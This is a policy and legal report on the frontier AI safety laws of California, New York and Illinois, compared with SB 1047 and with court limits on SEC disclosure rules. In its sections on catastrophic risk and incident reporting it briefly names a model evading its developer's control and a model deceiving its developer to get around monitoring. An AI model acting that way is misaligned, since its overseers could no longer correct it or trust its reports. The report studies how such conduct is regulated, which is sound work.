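# Whether disclosure-based regulation can carry substantive safety obligations for AI developers

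## Disclosure duties, conduct duties and the frontier AI laws that combine them

Disclosure-based regulation requires a company to report or publish information, whether to a regulator, investors or the public, but leaves the company to decide how to act. American securities law relies largely on this method, and nutrition labels work the same way. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have applied it to the companies that train the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. The three laws require these companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a state office within a fixed time.

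Disclosure-based regulation suits a legislature that does not know what safe development looks like, because the legislature does not have to write the safety standard. But a disclosure rule achieves little if it does not change how companies build models, and one that puts strong pressure on them to change their conduct invites a lawsuit. A company can argue that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority, or that the government has violated the First Amendment, which limits its power to compel speech as well as to ban it. How much control the courts will allow a state depends on exactly what the company must say or do.

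### From reporting a fact to following one's own rules

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to report or publish information, and it does not itself determine how the company must otherwise act. A conduct duty is a legal duty to do something or refrain from it, such as testing a model or withholding its release. Several kinds of duty fall between these two, and they differ in how much they influence behaviour. This report uses the example of an invented developer, Marlow, which sells access to a large model and is about to release a more capable one.

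The lightest duty is to report a fact. Marlow must publish its model's release date and the languages the model supports, or tell a state office that an intruder copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters adjusted in training, which anyone would need to run the model) on a certain day. An outsider could check such a statement against records, and two honest employees would write roughly the same one. The duty does not require Marlow to improve its security, but Marlow does have to keep records good enough to notice a theft, and its managers know that an official will read about any future theft.

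Reporting a judgment about risk requires more work. Suppose Marlow must state whether its new model could give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. Marlow has no record that answers this question. To answer it, the company has to choose tests, run them and decide how much help is too much, and competent people inside the company may disagree about the result. If the law accepts "we have not looked" as an answer, Marlow can comply without assessing the risk. Otherwise, the duty to report includes a duty to assess. Marlow also has to take a position in its own name on a contested question, which makes the duty easier to challenge as compelled speech.

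Some laws set a standard and let companies depart from it if they explain why. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, to give the reason. A similar rule for Marlow might set independent testing before release as the standard. Marlow could still release its model without that testing if it published its reasons. Under such a rule, the government decides what good practice is, and a company with poor reasons for departing from it may choose to comply rather than publish them.

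A company that must publish its own safety rules still decides what they contain. The state specifies only the topics, so Marlow must set out which capabilities would worry it, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. On its own, this duty may constrain a company less than a duty to explain itself against a demanding outside standard, so the ranking is rough at this point. A careful developer only has to publish what it already does, but one without rules has to write some or reveal that it has none, and somebody can then enforce whatever it writes.

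An adherence duty requires a developer to do what its own published document states, which makes those statements enforceable. Suppose Marlow has written that it will not release a model above its biological-weapons threshold until two named safeguards work. Its new model crosses the threshold, a competitor has just launched, and one safeguard is not ready. If the law required only publication, Marlow could release the model and face no penalty for the release itself, but under an adherence duty the release is a violation. The adherence duty is thus a conduct duty whose terms Marlow writes, and Marlow can try to escape it by writing vaguely or by amending the document before the release.

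An ordinary conduct duty goes further, because the legislature itself forbids Marlow to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, regardless of what Marlow has written.

### Whom the three laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core regulatory template.

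The unofficial copy of the Californian statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions nearly word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

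If Marlow used 2 × 10^26 operations and took in $800 million last year, it is a large frontier developer in all three states. A start-up that used the same amount of computing power but had $40 million in revenue is only a frontier developer, so most of the heavier duties don't apply to it. New York further limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges.

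The laws address catastrophic risk and little else. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
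- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already available elsewhere in substantially similar form. It also does not cover discrimination, small frauds or harm to a single user.

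### What developers must publish and file

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Every large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The framework must address ten topics, including the capability thresholds used to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

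California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it, which gives the state a better argument against a document with little detail. None of the three texts sets a threshold, prescribes a test or specifies a level of security. On a plain reading, Marlow could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining candidly that it seldom uses them.

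Marlow must review the framework every year. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is the closest the three laws come to the comply-or-explain form, but Marlow explains departures from its own earlier text, not from a standard that officials chose. Because of the 30-day window, a weaker rule can also be in use for a month before outsiders learn of it.

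Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. So Marlow, unlike the start-up, must report judgments as well as facts. Illinois requires Marlow's summaries to be in a machine-readable format. All three states accept the system cards that developers publish with new models, if they contain the required information.

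Deployment means making a model available to a third party, so a model that Marlow uses only internally triggers no transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer must confidentially send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the other schedule and notifies the office, while in New York the office must agree to it. The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework may close this gap, because Marlow had to describe in it how it assesses internal use and must then do as it described.

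The filings go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. The states exempt these filings from public-records laws. In the documents it publishes, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

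Incident reports follow the same confidential route. The statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

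Only the last can occur before anyone comes to harm. If a thief copies Marlow's weights and nobody is hurt, Marlow doesn't owe any of the three states an incident report for the theft itself. A report contains the date, a short plain statement of what happened and the reasons the event qualifies. Giving those reasons takes judgment, because Marlow has to describe its own accident in the statute's terms.

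California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting until an internal investigation is finished. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

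### Where the statutes regulate conduct

California's law mentions only transparency in its title, but it also regulates conduct by requiring developers to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks. The New York and Illinois laws impose similar duties. Each law's penalty section lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a separate violation from failure to publish. Marlow can therefore publish every required page on time and still owe a penalty for releasing its model without the promised safeguard.

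The ban on false statements is also a conduct duty, since it regulates speech without requiring anyone to speak. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. The ban is not limited to required documents, so on its face it covers a newspaper interview with Marlow's chief executive. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was also reasonable under the circumstances.

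From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the administrative costs. A developer meets the filing requirement by supplying its names, addresses, contacts and major owners. Neither law lets the state refuse a statement because of what a model can do, so the scheme resembles registration more than licensing. The administrative penalty is $1,000 for each day without a filing, on top of any unpaid costs.

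Only the Illinois law requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, Marlow must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Marlow must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, but may set security rules such as on-site reading or limits on note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Marlow must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

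Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that the processes operate as intended. That is fair, but under the statute the auditor examines only compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, which includes compliance with the framework Marlow wrote. An auditor who found that Marlow had followed a weak framework perfectly would have to report substantial compliance.

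The table sorts the duties by kind and shows where the states part company.

| Duty | Kind | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Disclosure | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Follow the framework | Conduct (adherence) | Same date | Same date | Same date |
| Publish a report with each new model | Disclosure | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 (no later date in the text) |
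| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summarise internal-use risk for the state | Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File a statement before operating | Conduct in form, disclosure in content | No | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Make no misleading safety statements | Conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | Conduct, then disclosure of the result | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
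| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Conduct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest main civil penalty | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

MultiState notes that the final version of New York's law, which came out of bargaining, omitted third-party audits and whistleblower protections and cut the fines in the original proposal.

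In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. All three penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. The $40 million start-up must publish its transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no fine under these sections if it doesn't. Other laws may still apply to it, since each Act leaves existing legal duties in place.

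### What California took out after SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, contained a safety standard of its own. That makes it different in kind from SB 53, although Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of that law. SB 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows Newsom's veto before the Senate by 29 September.

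In AGORA's copy, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to protect it against intruders, build the capability to shut it down fully and promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. They also had to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or harms of similar gravity. Before release, they had to assess the model and keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to replicate them. Unlike the later laws, the bill also barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

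Suppose Marlow's tests show an unreasonable risk, but its published rules permit release at that level. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release, while SB 53 allows it as long as Marlow publishes its summaries and misleads nobody. The quality of the written rules would also have mattered under SB 1047, because a court weighing reasonable care could have asked whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparable models. Under SB 53, a framework does not break any rule merely by being weaker than every competitor's.

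SB 53 also has weaker enforcement than SB 1047. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model above the bill's main cost threshold of $100 million, the maximum first penalty would have exceeded $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages and an injunction, whereas SB 53's penalty section for developers provides only for monetary penalties. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that companies renting out large computing clusters identify customers capable of training models covered by the bill, and its Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved binding audit rules and updated coverage thresholds.

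Published safety rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a developer's duty to follow its own safety document all survived from SB 1047 in some form, though the incident duty narrowed. Under SB 1047, the theft of model weights would by itself have been reportable within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, due care appears only in a legislative finding that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and no operative section makes it a duty. The yearly audit that SB 1047 would have started in 2026 returned in Illinois, where it tests compliance with a much lighter set of rules.

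### Two legal limits, and how courts apply them

An agency has only the powers and purposes that a legislature gives it in its statutory mandate, and a rule outside that mandate is invalid, however sensible it may be. The three states' mandates differ widely. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and its express power to make regulations under the Act covers designating federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. New York's office may adopt rules to implement the whole Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. If that office ordered Marlow to withhold any model that failed a government test, Marlow would reply that the New York State Senate's text provides for reporting and publication but not for blocking a release.

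That reply would fail if New York's legislature enacted the same ban itself, because Marlow could not claim that lawmakers lacked a mandate. The First Amendment, however, binds legislatures as well as agencies, and it restricts disclosure duties more than conduct duties. An order to install a shutdown mechanism compels no statement, but an order to publish an opinion about risk does, and depending on the content courts may apply anything from a lenient test to one that few laws survive. California's turn from conduct to disclosure therefore made its law more open to First Amendment challenge, although a developer could have argued that SB 1047 also restricted speech, for instance by limiting the publication of model weights. Companies may also challenge state AI laws on other grounds, such as conflict with federal law.

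In most such disputes, the court first decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement of a law against the challenger while the case proceeds. The challenger must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning usually determines whether the court grants the injunction, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm. The ruling is a prediction based on early evidence, so the same judge may reach a different conclusion after trial.

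Marlow can bring a facial challenge, which attacks a provision as a whole, or an as-applied challenge. In a facial challenge under the First Amendment, it must show that the provision's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones, so the court has to consider everyone the provision covers and everything it requires of them. In an as-applied challenge, Marlow argues only that the provision is unlawful in Marlow's case, for example because the state has demanded a particular statement about its new model. That is easier to prove, and if Marlow wins, the duty still applies to other developers.

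All three Acts provide for severability, meaning that the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes down one provision. California's clause preserves whatever "can be given effect without the invalid provision". If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it could be unclear whether the duty to follow that framework meets this test.

Courts usually remedy an unlawful federal agency rule by vacatur, which means setting the rule aside, generally for everyone. Sometimes they leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it. If a statute is unlawful, they instead forbid officials to enforce it. A higher court can also vacate a lower court's decision, which cancels its effect. Federal appeals normally go to panels of three judges. The losing party may then ask for review en banc, by the full court or, in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, usually by eleven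 judges. When the Ninth Circuit grants en banc review, the panel's opinion stops being binding precedent, sometimes many months after lawyers and legislators have begun to rely on it.

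## When a disclosure rule goes beyond an agency's statute

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has had to defend its disclosure power in court more often than any other agency. That power comes mainly from two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that offer securities to the public to disclose financial and management information. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulates the exchanges where investors later trade those securities, and requires listed companies to keep reporting. The statutes use broad language, allowing the SEC to require what is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Companies, investors and the SEC have argued for fifty years over what such language allows the SEC to require.

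### Disclosure and fairness in the 1970s

The Supreme Court case *Santa Fe Industries, Inc. v. Green* (1977) arose from a merger. Santa Fe owned 95 per cent of Kirby Lumber and wanted the rest. Delaware law let a parent company with at least 90 per cent of a subsidiary's stock absorb it without the other shareholders' consent, although they could ask a Delaware court to set a fair price. Santa Fe offered them $150 a share. It also sent them a bank's valuation of $125 a share and an appraisal of Kirby's physical assets at $640 a share. Some shareholders thought their stock was worth at least $772 a share. Instead of going to the Delaware court, they sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, arguing that an unfair merger was itself a fraud.

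The Court disagreed. The section of the Exchange Act behind Rule 10b-5 covers "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the shareholders had not identified any material fact that Santa Fe had hidden or misstated. The Court described the Act's fundamental purpose as a "philosophy of full disclosure" and wrote that once a company has made full and fair disclosure, the fairness of the terms is "at most a tangential concern of the statute". The Court was also reluctant to replace state corporate law with federal law unless Congress had clearly asked for it.

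Because this was a private lawsuit about fraud, the Court did not have to decide what information the SEC may demand. Companies have since cited the decision against SEC rules that regulate conduct, while defenders of disclosure rules cite it to argue that disclosure is the purpose of the Exchange Act.

Two years later, in Natural Resources Defense Council v. SEC (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, found that Congress had given the SEC broad discretion over whether to require information beyond what the statutes list. Environmental and other groups had asked the SEC to make companies report in detail on their environmental effects and equal employment records. The SEC adopted only narrow environmental requirements, such as reporting the material costs of complying with environmental law. It took the view that its power to act in the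 public interest did not generally let it require disclosure solely to promote social goals unrelated to the securities laws. The court upheld the SEC's decision.

The case remains one of the strongest judicial endorsements of the SEC's discretion, but the court was upholding the SEC's decision not to require something. It did not hold that the agency could have imposed everything the groups wanted.

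### One share, one vote

In 1984 General Motors announced that it would issue a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The New York Stock Exchange had long required one vote per share. It was unwilling to enforce that requirement, and after two years it asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC wrote its own rule instead. Rule 19c-4, adopted in July 1988, barred exchanges from listing a company's stock if the company did anything that nullified, restricted or disparately reduced the voting rights of existing common shareholders. The bar applied even if those shareholders had voted for the change.

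The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990). The Exchange Act allowed the SEC to amend an exchange's rules "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act, so the agency had to name a purpose that Rule 19c-4 served. It relied chiefly on section 14, which regulates the solicitation of proxies, the authorisations that let someone else vote for an absent shareholder. The SEC argued that Congress had enacted section 14 to ensure fair shareholder suffrage, and it could cite a 1934 House report that called fair corporate suffrage an important right. On this argument, a company that took votes away from its shareholders was defeating the section's purpose.

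The court accepted that one could describe section 14 this way, but a purpose can be described at any level of generality. Congress also wanted capital markets to work better, for example, and that purpose would justify almost any rule. The court therefore defined the purpose by the means Congress had chosen, which in section 14 was mainly disclosure. Insiders had been collecting proxies without telling shareholders how they would use them, and Congress responded by making sure shareholders had the information they needed to vote. Rule 19c-4, by contrast, took a decision away from shareholders even after full disclosure and a properly run vote.

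The SEC distrusted such votes because it found that collective action problems could lead even well-informed shareholders to approve changes that harmed them. A small investor, for example, has little reason to study a proposal when one vote will not affect the result. The court did not question the SEC's finding, but took it as a sign that the agency was stretching the Act, because Congress had assumed in 1934 that informed voting could work. If the SEC thought that assumption wrong, the court wrote, "it must turn to Congress".

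The court classed the rule as corporate governance because it distributed power among a company's owners and managers, as state corporate law does. In 1934 a Senate committee had said it did not intend to let the SEC interfere in the management of corporations. The judges also asked what limits the SEC's theory had. If voting rights were close enough to proxy regulation for the SEC to regulate them, so were independent directors, audit committees, shareholder quorums and the approval of large transactions. When the judges asked the SEC's lawyer which state rules lay outside fair suffrage, he conceded only that further intrusions "would present more difficult situations". The only limit the agency offered was the special history of the New York Stock Exchange's voting rule, which came up a few times in 9,500 pages of Senate testimony.

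The SEC's other arguments failed for similar reasons. The court read a phrase about protecting "investors and the public interest" as covering only matters similar to the standards for running an exchange that were listed before it. The SEC also argued that exchanges would compete for listings by lowering their voting standards, but the court replied that this theory could bring all of state corporate law under federal control.

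In *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*, Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor who thought the decision correct, called the rule the SEC's most direct regulation of corporate governance up to that time. The SEC did not seek further review. The court had objected to the agency going beyond disclosure but left open whether other provisions might support a similar rule. An official who wanted to influence companies could reasonably conclude that requiring disclosure was the safer way to do it.

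### Diverse directors, or an explanation

In 2020 Nasdaq proposed rules of this kind for the more than 3,300 companies it lists. Each company would publish statistics, in a standard format, on its directors' self-reported gender, race and LGBTQ+ status. It would also have at least two diverse directors or explain why it did not. To meet the target, most companies would need one woman and one other director who was LGBTQ+ or from an underrepresented racial minority. The targets were easier for small boards, smaller companies and foreign companies.

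An exchange needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with the Exchange Act and reject one that is not. Since 1975 the Act has also barred exchanges from using their authority under it to regulate "matters not related to the purposes" of the Act.

The SEC approved Nasdaq's board diversity rules in 2021 by three votes to two. It found mixed evidence that diverse boards improve a company's performance and did not rely on that claim. Large investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard wanted comparable information about boards to use when investing and voting, and the SEC considered that reason enough.

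Two groups challenged the approval in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel upheld the rules in October 2023. Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges, while Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the court's 16 active judges (Cooley PubCo, 2024). The full court reheard the case and vacated the SEC's approval by nine votes to eight on 11 December 2024, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024).

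Judge Andrew Oldham's majority opinion held that a disclosure rule fits the Exchange Act only if the SEC shows that it is connected to "an actual, enumerated purpose of the Act". The majority looked for these purposes in the Act's text and history. Congress passed the Act in 1934 mainly to stop fraud, market manipulation and excessive speculation. It let the SEC require basic corporate and financial information, such as balance sheets, bylaws and directors' pay, because companies that could hide their finances could cheat investors or feed speculation. In 1975 Congress added the goal of increasing competition in securities trading. The majority accepted that the Act also had ancillary purposes, including fair shareholder voting, but it found no general purpose of telling investors whatever they might want to know.

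The majority narrowly read the three phrases in the Act that the SEC had relied on. It took "just and equitable principles of trade" to mean ethical conduct in the securities business, and it knew of no custom in that business that obliged a company to explain the make-up of its board. It took a "free and open market" to mean one in which traders could execute transactions cheaply and competitively. As in the 1990 case, "investors and the public interest" came at the end of a list, so the majority limited it to the kinds of harm that the Act targets. The majority said that an exchange could not, for example, adopt a rule to protect investors from the dangers of tobacco.

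The majority indicated that Nasdaq could have justified publishing the statistics if it had shown that diverse boards produce more reliable financial reports. To justify the duty to explain, Nasdaq would have had to show that companies with good reasons for lacking diverse directors were better governed than companies with no reason, and it offered no evidence of this.

The SEC and Nasdaq argued that the rules left every company free to choose its own directors. The majority replied that Nasdaq itself had described its targets as "aspirational diversity objectives". It said that making companies explain why they had missed those targets was a "public-shaming penalty", not a disclosure requirement. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024) had similarly argued that Congress had not authorised "regulatory shaming".

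This reasoning could be used against other comply-or-explain rules, since they all put some pressure on a company to meet a standard it did not choose. But the reasoning does not rule them out. The majority regarded independent directors as a plausible safeguard against fraud, so it would probably have accepted a rule requiring companies to have them or explain why they do not.

#### The major questions doctrine

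The majority supported its reading with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The companies on Nasdaq were together worth more than $25 trillion, and the majority believed that the rules were an attempt to change their internal structure. Diversity was also one of the most divisive subjects in the country. Since 1934, the SEC had never claimed a power to impose diversity requirements on boards. The majority would have expected Congress to give that power, if at all, to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or the Justice Department. The states also ordinarily regulate how companies govern themselves. The majority concluded that the three general phrases the SEC relied on were not clear authorisation.

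BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule* (2024) leads its account of the ruling with the major questions doctrine. In the opinion, the majority used the doctrine to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from text and history. This order matters for future cases because a smaller rule on a less controversial subject could avoid the doctrine and still fail for lack of a statutory purpose.

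#### The dissent

Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, argued that the majority had overlooked that Nasdaq wrote the rules. Nasdaq is a private company that competes with other exchanges and contracts with the companies it lists. Congress told the SEC to approve an exchange's rule if it met the statutory requirements, and did not invite the agency to substitute its own policy. Higginson saw the court's role as even narrower, limited to deciding whether the SEC had been arbitrary in approving Nasdaq's rules.

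The dissenters also saw a clear statutory purpose, citing *Santa Fe* and later cases that describe full disclosure as the fundamental purpose of the Exchange Act. They argued that investors across the economy wanted to know about the people in charge of their money, and that the existing information was inconsistent and hard to compare. As for shaming, they noted that Nasdaq would check only that a company had filed an explanation, so a company could comply by writing that it did not consider the information useful to investors. They also noted that the challengers had abandoned their major questions argument before the rehearing.

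*Business Roundtable* gives some support to the point about private rules. The D.C. Circuit read the clause about matters "not related to the purposes" as a limit on an exchange's governmental power over its members, who are mostly brokers. An exchange does not use that power when it sets conditions for listing a company's stock, so on this reading those conditions need not relate to the Act's purposes. The Fifth Circuit majority applied the clause to listing rules without discussing this interpretation, so the D.C. Circuit might have upheld Nasdaq's rules.

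The day after the ruling, Nasdaq announced that it would not seek further review and that companies no longer had to follow the rules. The decision is binding precedent only in the Fifth Circuit, but in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024), Dechert expects that court to be receptive to challenges against similar requirements. In *5th Circuit Again Adopts Restrictive View of Exchange Act Purposes* (2024), Davis Wright Tremaine counts the decision as the court's third important ruling that year requiring an agency's rules to fit squarely within its statute. The challengers also made constitutional arguments, which the majority did not need to reach.

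### The argument against disclosure for other ends

The case against rules like Nasdaq's has three premises:

- An agency has only the power that the legislature has delegated to it.
- The purposes of the statute limit that power, even where the wording is general.
- A disclosure rule meant to change conduct serves whatever purpose lies behind that change, and the statute may not include it.

If all three hold, a rule can exceed an agency's power even though it demands nothing except information.

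Nearly everyone agrees that agencies have only the power Congress delegates to them, but there is disagreement about how much it delegated to the SEC. The SEC's defenders can argue that Congress made its grants broad on purpose. Legislators in 1934 could be specific when they wanted to, and they listed items such as balance sheets and bylaws. When they added words like "necessary or appropriate in the public interest", they presumably expected the SEC to deal with matters they could not foresee. The D.C. Circuit treated the agency's discretion as broad in 1979. A court that limits such words to the abuses of the 1920s may be overriding Congress's choice while claiming to follow it.

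But broad wording does not give an agency unlimited power. *Business Roundtable* relied here on a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Federal Power Commission, which regulated energy companies, could not use its "public interest" mandate to oversee their compliance with civil rights law. Congress had written the mandate for other purposes. Many statutes contain similar phrases, and without some limit each would let an agency regulate nearly anything. There must therefore be a limit, but judges cannot determine where it lies from this reasoning alone.

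That makes the choice of purposes the most contestable step. The D.C. Circuit warned that an agency can state a purpose so broadly that it justifies anything, but a court can also state one so narrowly that it excludes the rule under review. "Full disclosure" and "preventing fraud, manipulation and speculation" are both fair descriptions of the Exchange Act's purposes, and the outcome of the Nasdaq case depended on which the judges preferred. The majority rejected full disclosure as a purpose in its own right because an exchange could then make directors reveal their religion or their vote for president. But the limits of the majority's own list are unclear, since it allows unspecified ancillary purposes.

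The two courts also set different limits on the agency's authority. The D.C. Circuit distinguished disclosure from corporate governance, whereas the Fifth Circuit asked which harm a rule addresses. A duty to publish statistics about directors seems permissible under the D.C. Circuit's 1990 approach, but the Fifth Circuit rejected one in 2024. The Fifth Circuit saw a requirement to have independent directors as a reasonable guard against fraud, but the D.C. Circuit had listed it among the matters that states traditionally govern.

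One objection to the claim about conduct is that all disclosure changes conduct. A company that must publish its directors' pay may well pay them differently. Congress chose a comply-or-explain rule for codes of ethics in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it must have cared whether companies adopted the codes. Even the Supreme Court, in a passage that the Fifth Circuit majority quoted against the SEC, said that full disclosure is meant to achieve "a high standard of business ethics in the securities industry", which is a matter of conduct.

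A rule therefore cannot be invalid merely because it changes behaviour, or because its author hoped it would. The objection narrows the argument to whether the statute allows the agency to pursue the intended change. This version is much easier to defend, and it fits the majority's acceptance of rules on independent directors. It also makes the written record important. Nasdaq had told the SEC that companies needed "an additional regulatory impetus" to diversify their boards and that the rules might influence corporate conduct. The SEC approved the rules on another ground, investors' demand for information, but the majority still used Nasdaq's description of its aims to reject the claim that the rules were only about disclosure. This is an awkward result for a body of law about transparency, because an exchange that was less open about its aims would have left its opponents less evidence.

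### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under Chevron, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of its statute if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was passed and has held it consistently.

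*Loper Bright* would not have changed the result in 1990. The D.C. Circuit assumed that it owed the SEC deference under *Chevron* and struck down Rule 19c-4 anyway, because it found Congress's intent clear. The Fifth Circuit majority did not rely heavily on *Loper Bright* either, and cited it for the modest point that courts read words in context.

The end of Chevron deference matters most where a statute could reasonably be read either way. Suppose the SEC requires companies to report on their suppliers' labour practices, and a judge is unsure whether "protection of investors" covers such a rule. Under Chevron, the judge would have deferred to the SEC's reasonable reading. Now the SEC has to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one.

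Agencies still have discretion after *Loper Bright*. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, and words such as "appropriate" can be a sign of this. The court then determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The SEC can still decide which details of a company's debts to require and in what format, much as the 1979 decision would suggest, but courts no longer defer to its view of where its discretion ends.

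*Loper Bright* puts an agency and its challenger on an equal footing when they dispute a statute's meaning. The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle that favours the challenger when a rule has great economic or political significance, because the agency then needs more than a plausible reading of the statute.

### The climate rule that no court has judged

The SEC's climate rules of March 2024 could have tested these limits on a much larger scale. They required public companies to disclose climate-related risks, their steps to manage them, and certain financial effects of severe weather. Larger companies also had to report material greenhouse-gas emissions, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Challengers sued, and their cases were consolidated in the Eighth Circuit. The SEC suspended the rules before they took effect.

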